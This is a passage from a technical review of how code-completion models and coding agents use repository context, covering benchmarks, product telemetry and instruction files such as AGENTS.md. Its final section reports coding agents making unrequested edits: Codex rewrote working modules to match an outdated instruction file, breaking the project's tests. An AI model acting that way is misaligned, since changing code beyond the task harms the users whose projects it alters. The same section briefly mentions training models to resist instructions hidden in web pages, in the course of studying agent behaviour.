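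With familiar functions, the opposite can happen. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters solve short Python problems, then told them that a function or operator in their solution was deprecated. The models mostly kept using it. The Bayesian account can explain this as strong prior knowledge outweighing one line of evidence. The models may also have been copying the function's name from the warning.

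The effect of file order is hard to interpret. One OpenCoder copy scored 48.3% with the most relevant file last and 43.2% with it first. But Sapronov and Glukhov removed the beginning of prompts that were too long, so some of the most relevant code may have been missing when that file came first.

### Evidence from inside code models

Few studies have looked at how code models use context internally. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) examines how CodeLlama closes brackets, a syntactic task. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) is closer to the lookups that completion needs. It traces how a transformer trained on toy programs follows a chain such as `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q` to find the value of `z`. A model completing `converter.` needs a similar step to connect the variable with its class.

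Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that copying and inference both occur in code models. They gave the models a Python function with a description but no body. Such a function could come from a finished program, where code should follow, or from a programming exercise, where a placeholder such as `pass` or "Your code here" would be normal.

When the function above contained a placeholder, the models usually wrote one too. The median model wrote the same placeholder 93% to 98% of the time, depending on the placeholder's form, and almost never wrote a different one. This is good evidence of copying, because a model that had only inferred "this is an exercise" should sometimes have written its own most common placeholder instead.

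In another test, the models had no code to copy, only a comment above the function that suggested either an exercise or a finished solution. Placeholders were 37.6 percentage points more common with the exercise comments, and all 23 models compared produced more of them. Some of these comments contained instructions such as "fill in the functions", but changing a single word in a file path, such as `starter` to `solution`, also had an effect. The models evidently used the comment to infer what kind of file it was.

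The two effects also depend on different parts of the network. In three models of up to 7 billion parameters, blocking the first half of the layers from attending to the comment removed 77% to 87% of the comment's effect. The second half mattered more for the neighbouring function, and blocking those layers from attending to it removed 55% to 92% of its effect.

Induction heads did little of the copying. Switching off the 16 heads that attended most to the neighbouring function's body removed 28% to 58% of the copying effect, while switching off 16 random heads removed at most 4%. But of the 12 heads with the largest individual effects, only one or two in each model passed the test for induction heads, so the step-by-step account of `camel_to_snake` may describe only a small part of how code models copy.

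Results from real GitHub files offer some support for overlap with training data as an explanation. Unfinished functions cluster in these files, and the models' completions followed the same pattern. After an earlier unfinished function, the median model left 34.5% of functions unfinished, close to the real share of 34.3%. This tendency also caused mistakes. Where the real file had code, an earlier unfinished function raised the rate of wrong placeholders from 0.5% to 7.1%. The close match may be partly due to memorization, since many of these files were probably in the training data.

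All the context in Zhang and colleagues' tests came from the same file, so it is still an open question whether the same heads copy a method name from a chunk retrieved from another file.

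## Evidence from coding assistants in use

Companies with code completion tools also measure what their users do, because a benchmark can't record whether a programmer wanted a suggestion. GitHub, ByteDance and JetBrains have published such measurements of their own products, which outsiders can't repeat. The usual measure is the *acceptance rate*, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept.

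### Open tabs in GitHub Copilot

Copilot's "neighboring tabs" feature compares the code around the cursor with the other files open in the editor and adds matching pieces to the prompt. GitHub (2023) credits the feature with a 5% relative increase in acceptance. Users accepted 26% of suggestions around the time of Copilot's general release, according to ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness*. From that baseline, a 5% relative increase would be a modest gain of 1.3 percentage points, to 27.3%.

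GitHub tuned the feature with A/B tests, which give different versions of a tool to different users at the same time. Suggestions were best when the bar for adding a match to the prompt was very low. This fits the Codex result, where random code did little harm on average. If a poor match does little harm, leaving out a useful one is the worse mistake.

GitHub's later figures don't isolate the effect of context. When Copilot moved beyond Codex, it received both a new model and a new context filter. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* reports only their combined effect, a 6% relative increase in acceptance and a 13% improvement in latency. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a later custom model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of accepted and retained characters by 20%, but those gains come from changing the model.

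### Three sources of context at ByteDance

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ContextModule*, describe a completion tool that ByteDance built for its own programmers. It adds code from three sources:

- code the programmer recently visited, chosen by counting cursor clicks in the last five files
- similar code, ranked by Jaccard similarity after splitting names such as `getUserCreditInfo` into words
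- definitions of functions and data structures, looked up in a graph of the repository

In one example, the programmer needed the method `LineAndColumn`. Without the definition of the structure that contains this method, the model called `LineColumnForPosition`, which doesn't exist. This is the same kind of error as the invented method name in the `CaseConverter` example.

ByteDance released the three sources one after another. The table compares the rise in acceptance after each release with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's gain in offline tests. The offline score counts a completion as correct even if the model keeps writing after the right code.

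| Source, in order of release | Offline gain | Offline gain, relative | Acceptance gain in use, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently visited code | 1.7 to 2.6 points | 7% to 13% | 7.1% |
| Similar code | 6.8 to 11.9 points | 14% to 44% | 6.3% |
| Definitions | 1.7 to 11.2 points | 7% to 182% | 4.9% |

Adding similar code produced a much larger gain than adding recently visited code in the offline tests, but a slightly smaller one in use. Part of the reason may be that the prompt already contained recently visited code when similar code was added. The offline tests also differed. Guan and colleagues used recordings of real editing to test recently visited code, but for the other two sources they cut gaps into finished files, often where the added context was especially likely to matter, such as in the arguments of a function call. Programmers trigger completion in many other places too.

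These are before-and-after comparisons. Guan and colleagues describe no random assignment of users, and they didn't switch off individual sources to measure each one's contribution. They estimate an overall gain of more than 15%. The three gains compound to 19% if each is relative to the previous release.

Speed influenced the design as much as accuracy did. The team first looked up definitions through a language server, the kind of program that helped GPT-4 write Hazel code, but this usually took several hundred milliseconds, while a lookup in the graph takes at most 50. To find similar code within 80 milliseconds, the tool searches an index of at most 3,000 files, giving priority to those near the current file.

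### JetBrains' Mellum

Mellum is a family of completion models with 4 billion parameters that JetBrains trained for its code editors. Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) report in *Mellum* that the software collects files in order of their distance from the current file in the folder tree and retrieves the chunks most similar to the code around the cursor. In the editor, it also searches files the programmer recently used. Training couldn't include this search, because public repositories don't record which files somebody had open. The team trained on a mixture of selection methods so that the model wouldn't depend on any one method.

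JetBrains compared a version of Mellum running on its servers with a model one fortieth the size that runs on the user's computer. The table shows five of the nine languages. "Code from completion" is the share of characters that came from any completion, including the editor's older built-in completion.

| Language | Code from completion, local model | Code from completion, Mellum | Acceptance, local model | Acceptance, Mellum |
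|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25% | 39% | 26% | 34% |
| Kotlin | 32% | 45% | 28% | 31% |
| Java | 42% | 49% | 34% | 34% |
| PHP | 31% | 45% | 32% | 31% |
| Go | 37% | 46% | 42% | 38% |

A request typically takes 400 milliseconds, or 700 at busy times. The comparison between the local and cloud versions is weak evidence about cross-file context, because their models also differ in size and training, and their users may work differently.

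### Acceptance and correctness

In Go, programmers accepted a smaller share of Mellum's suggestions than of the local model's, yet more of their code came from completion when they used Mellum. Suggestion length would explain this if Mellum's suggestions were longer, since each accepted one would add more characters.

A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Suppose it shows 100 and the programmer accepts 30. If it hid the 40 it rates lowest, and the programmer would have accepted 4 of those, the rate would rise from 30% to 43% (26 of 60), but the programmer would receive fewer useful completions.

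Acceptance of a suggestion does not show that the code works. A programmer may accept a suggestion for its structure and then correct half of it, or reject correct code that appeared at the wrong moment. ITPro reports that GitHub said Copilot "doesn't test the code it suggests". Counting retained characters is a better measure because it excludes code that the programmer soon deletes, but retained code can still contain bugs that remain for years.

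Exact match has the opposite weakness of rejecting usable code. Pavlichenko and colleagues had people rate how useful completions were and compared the ratings with several automatic scores, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For completions of several lines, exact match reached only 0.28. Their own score, which counts lines from the top of the completion until one doesn't resemble any line of the original, reached 0.61. The gap was small for single lines, with 0.49 for exact match and 0.57 for their score. Most of the benchmark results on cross-file context concern single lines and calls, where exact match is a tolerable guide.

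### Replaying recorded editing sessions

A benchmark usually removes a piece of code from a finished file. The surrounding code is then in its final state, which it seldom was when the programmer wrote the missing piece. *RepoSim*, by Peng, Wu and colleagues, addresses this with a plug-in, used at ByteDance, that logs which files programmers open, where they move the cursor, what they type and whether they accept a suggestion. RepoSim can later restore the project as it was at any logged moment and test a different prompt or model.

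In a preliminary experiment, the team tested StarCoder2 on 3,637 recorded completions. The edit history in the table lists recent changes in the format of the version-control program Git, and is placed above the code. All scores measure exact match.

| Prompt | Python | Go | JavaScript | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code above the cursor | 17% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| With edit history | 27% | 29% | 30% | 33% |
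| With code below the cursor | 17% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| With both | 24% | 29% | 27% | 32% |

Including recent edits in the context raised exact match by 8 to 12 points, even though a list of changes followed by a source file is unusual text for a model to complete. Programmers often make related changes in several places, so the last edit can be a good guide to the next.

Code below the cursor didn't help at all, which is surprising because it produced most of Codex's gain on the Java projects. Those files were finished, so the later lines had already been written to fit the target. During real editing, the later code may not exist yet or may still need changing. StarCoder2 may also be poor at using code below the cursor. If unfinished code is the main reason, benchmarks built from finished files overstate the value of the code below the cursor. These benchmarks have a similar problem with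 calls to the target in other files, which leak information about it.

A replay can't show what the programmer would have done with a different suggestion, because the recording continues as it originally did. Peng and colleagues proposed training a classifier on recorded reactions to predict whether a user would accept a new completion, but they had not yet trained or tested it.

### Agents that gather their own context

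A completion tool sends the model one prompt and gets back one answer, while a coding agent works in a loop. The model generates a request for an action, such as a text search. The software carries it out and adds the output to the prompt, and the model then generates the next request. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), four agents averaged between 12 and 57 steps per task, depending on the agent and the test conditions.

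As a coding agent works, its prompt fills with search results, file excerpts, error messages and the agent's own edits. One poor search does less damage than in a completion tool, because the agent can search again. But mistakes can accumulate. If an agent writes a call to a method that doesn't exist, later searches will return that call as part of the repository.

Such a record looks nothing like a source file, but it may still be familiar to the model. Gloaguen and colleagues note that companies now train their models to use the tools of their own agents. These models have therefore trained on something similar to the arrangement that was new to Codex. Length remains a problem, since a long search can fill the context window.

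*ProjAgent* is an example of an agent built to find context for writing a single function. Chen, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *ProjAgent*, wanted it to find functions that follow a similar procedure even if they share few words with the target. In the astronomy library Astropy, for instance, one function rejects negative temperatures and another rejects negative neutrino masses. The second is a good model for the first, but a search for similar text would probably miss it. The system works as follows:

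1. A language model divides the target function's description into steps, such as checking the input.
2. The software compares each step with steps from other functions, using vectors taken from inside the language model.
3. An agent looks for further examples by listing folders, searching text and reading functions.
4. The language model checks the candidates and judges whether they are sufficient. If not, the search continues, for up to five rounds.
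5. The software adds definitions from files that the target's file imports, and the model writes the function.
6. A program checks the result for errors such as calls to missing methods, and the model corrects them.

When the search record gets too long, the language model summarizes it. The model keeps the task and the agent's proposals in full and briefly describes the files the agent only looked at.

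On REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 Python functions with tests, ProjAgent solved 41.14% of the tasks, SpecAgent 34.52% and embedding retrieval 28.83%, all using Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. The ProjAgent team had to rebuild SpecAgent from its description. ProjAgent runs the model far more often than simple retrieval does, so the extra computation may account for part of its lead over the simpler methods.

The evidence that similar procedures caused the gain is weak. In a test on Astropy, about 2% of all candidate pairs were similar according to the labels, which came mostly from another language model. Among pairs that passed the vector comparison, 5.4% were similar, and the comparison missed nearly three quarters of the similar pairs. Later checks therefore have to do most of the selection. Chen and colleagues also report that the score falls from 41.14% to 25.76% without the procedural examples. They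 say this test covered only Astropy's 85 problems, but 41.14% is the score for the whole benchmark. Elsewhere they give the complete system's Astropy score as 21.16%, so 41.14% and 25.76% can't both come from Astropy.

Exploring more of the repository may improve the agent's results. When the software analysed every function in Astropy in advance, the score rose from 21.16% to 25.12%, or three to four more problems solved. The gain is uncertain with so few problems, but it is consistent with ReCUBE, where dependency-graph tools also improved agents' results.

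### Repository instruction files

Developers can also write context for agents themselves, in an instruction file at the top level of the repository, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent software adds this file to the prompt at the start of each session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found such files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. Their median length was 818 words. On average, about half of the statements were rules and 30% described the project.

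Studies disagree on whether these files save time. For *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex (here OpenAI's newer coding agent) redo 124 small changes from ten projects with and without the file. With it, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. They checked 50 of the tasks for obviously incomplete work but did not test whether the code was correct.

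Gloaguen and colleagues ran tests on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. Compared with having no file, files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second. Files written by the projects' developers, which only the second set had, raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Generated files increased the cost by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites this work as showing that the files tend to reduce success, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

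The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the repository's files, which explains the higher cost. Repository overviews, which are common in such files, didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner, apparently because the agents could search for it themselves.

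Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found a possible reason for the conflicting results on time. One project's context file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and finished in about a quarter less time. Such a warning can save time, whereas instructions to run extra checks add time. However, this was a chance observation on five tasks, and Codex did not show the same effect.

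In Khatri's experiment, success rates were nearly the same with and without the instruction file. Claude Code solved 53.3% of tasks without it and 55.6% with it, and Codex solved 58.8% and 56.9%. With only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, the experiment would often have missed even a large effect. The failures are more informative. In one task, the code should have renewed a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Nothing in the instruction file would have corrected that. Khatri concludes that the agents' near misses came from faulty implementation, not from missing facts about the repository.

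Context may help more when it supplies facts that the model could not have learned in training. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports a test on functions that were new in version 16 of Next.js, the company's web framework. With a short index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, the agent passed every test. With "skills", which are instructions that an agent loads only when it judges them relevant, it passed at most 79%, and without an explicit reminder to use them it did no better than with no documentation. An agent may never look anything up if it doesn't recognise that its knowledge is outdated. Next.js now adds a notice to AGENTS.md that its functions may differ from the model's training data. This is one vendor's test of its own framework, but the result is consistent with the gains from documentation on private libraries.

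### Outdated instructions

An instruction file can itself become misleading context. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, the instructions for agents in its repository specified version 18 for another 13 days. Xu and Wu (2026) report this case in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 Python projects in which the instruction file specifies one convention and the code uses another. For example, the file might specify `print` while every module uses `logging`. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

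| | Without the extra sentence | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file | 90.1% | not given |
| Choices that followed the code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 89.4% | 100% |

The extra sentence, in the user's own instruction file, told the agent to follow the code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. Without that sentence, Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

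Xu and Wu think the agents preferred the file because it reaches the model as an instruction, while code arrives as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly by presenting the same file once as an instruction and once as tool output.

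It's also debatable whether following the file was a mistake. The task didn't indicate which source was out of date, and a team changing its conventions may update the file first and the code later. In that case, the added sentence would make an agent write more code that follows the old conventions. Rewriting modules that nobody asked an agent to touch is harder to defend.
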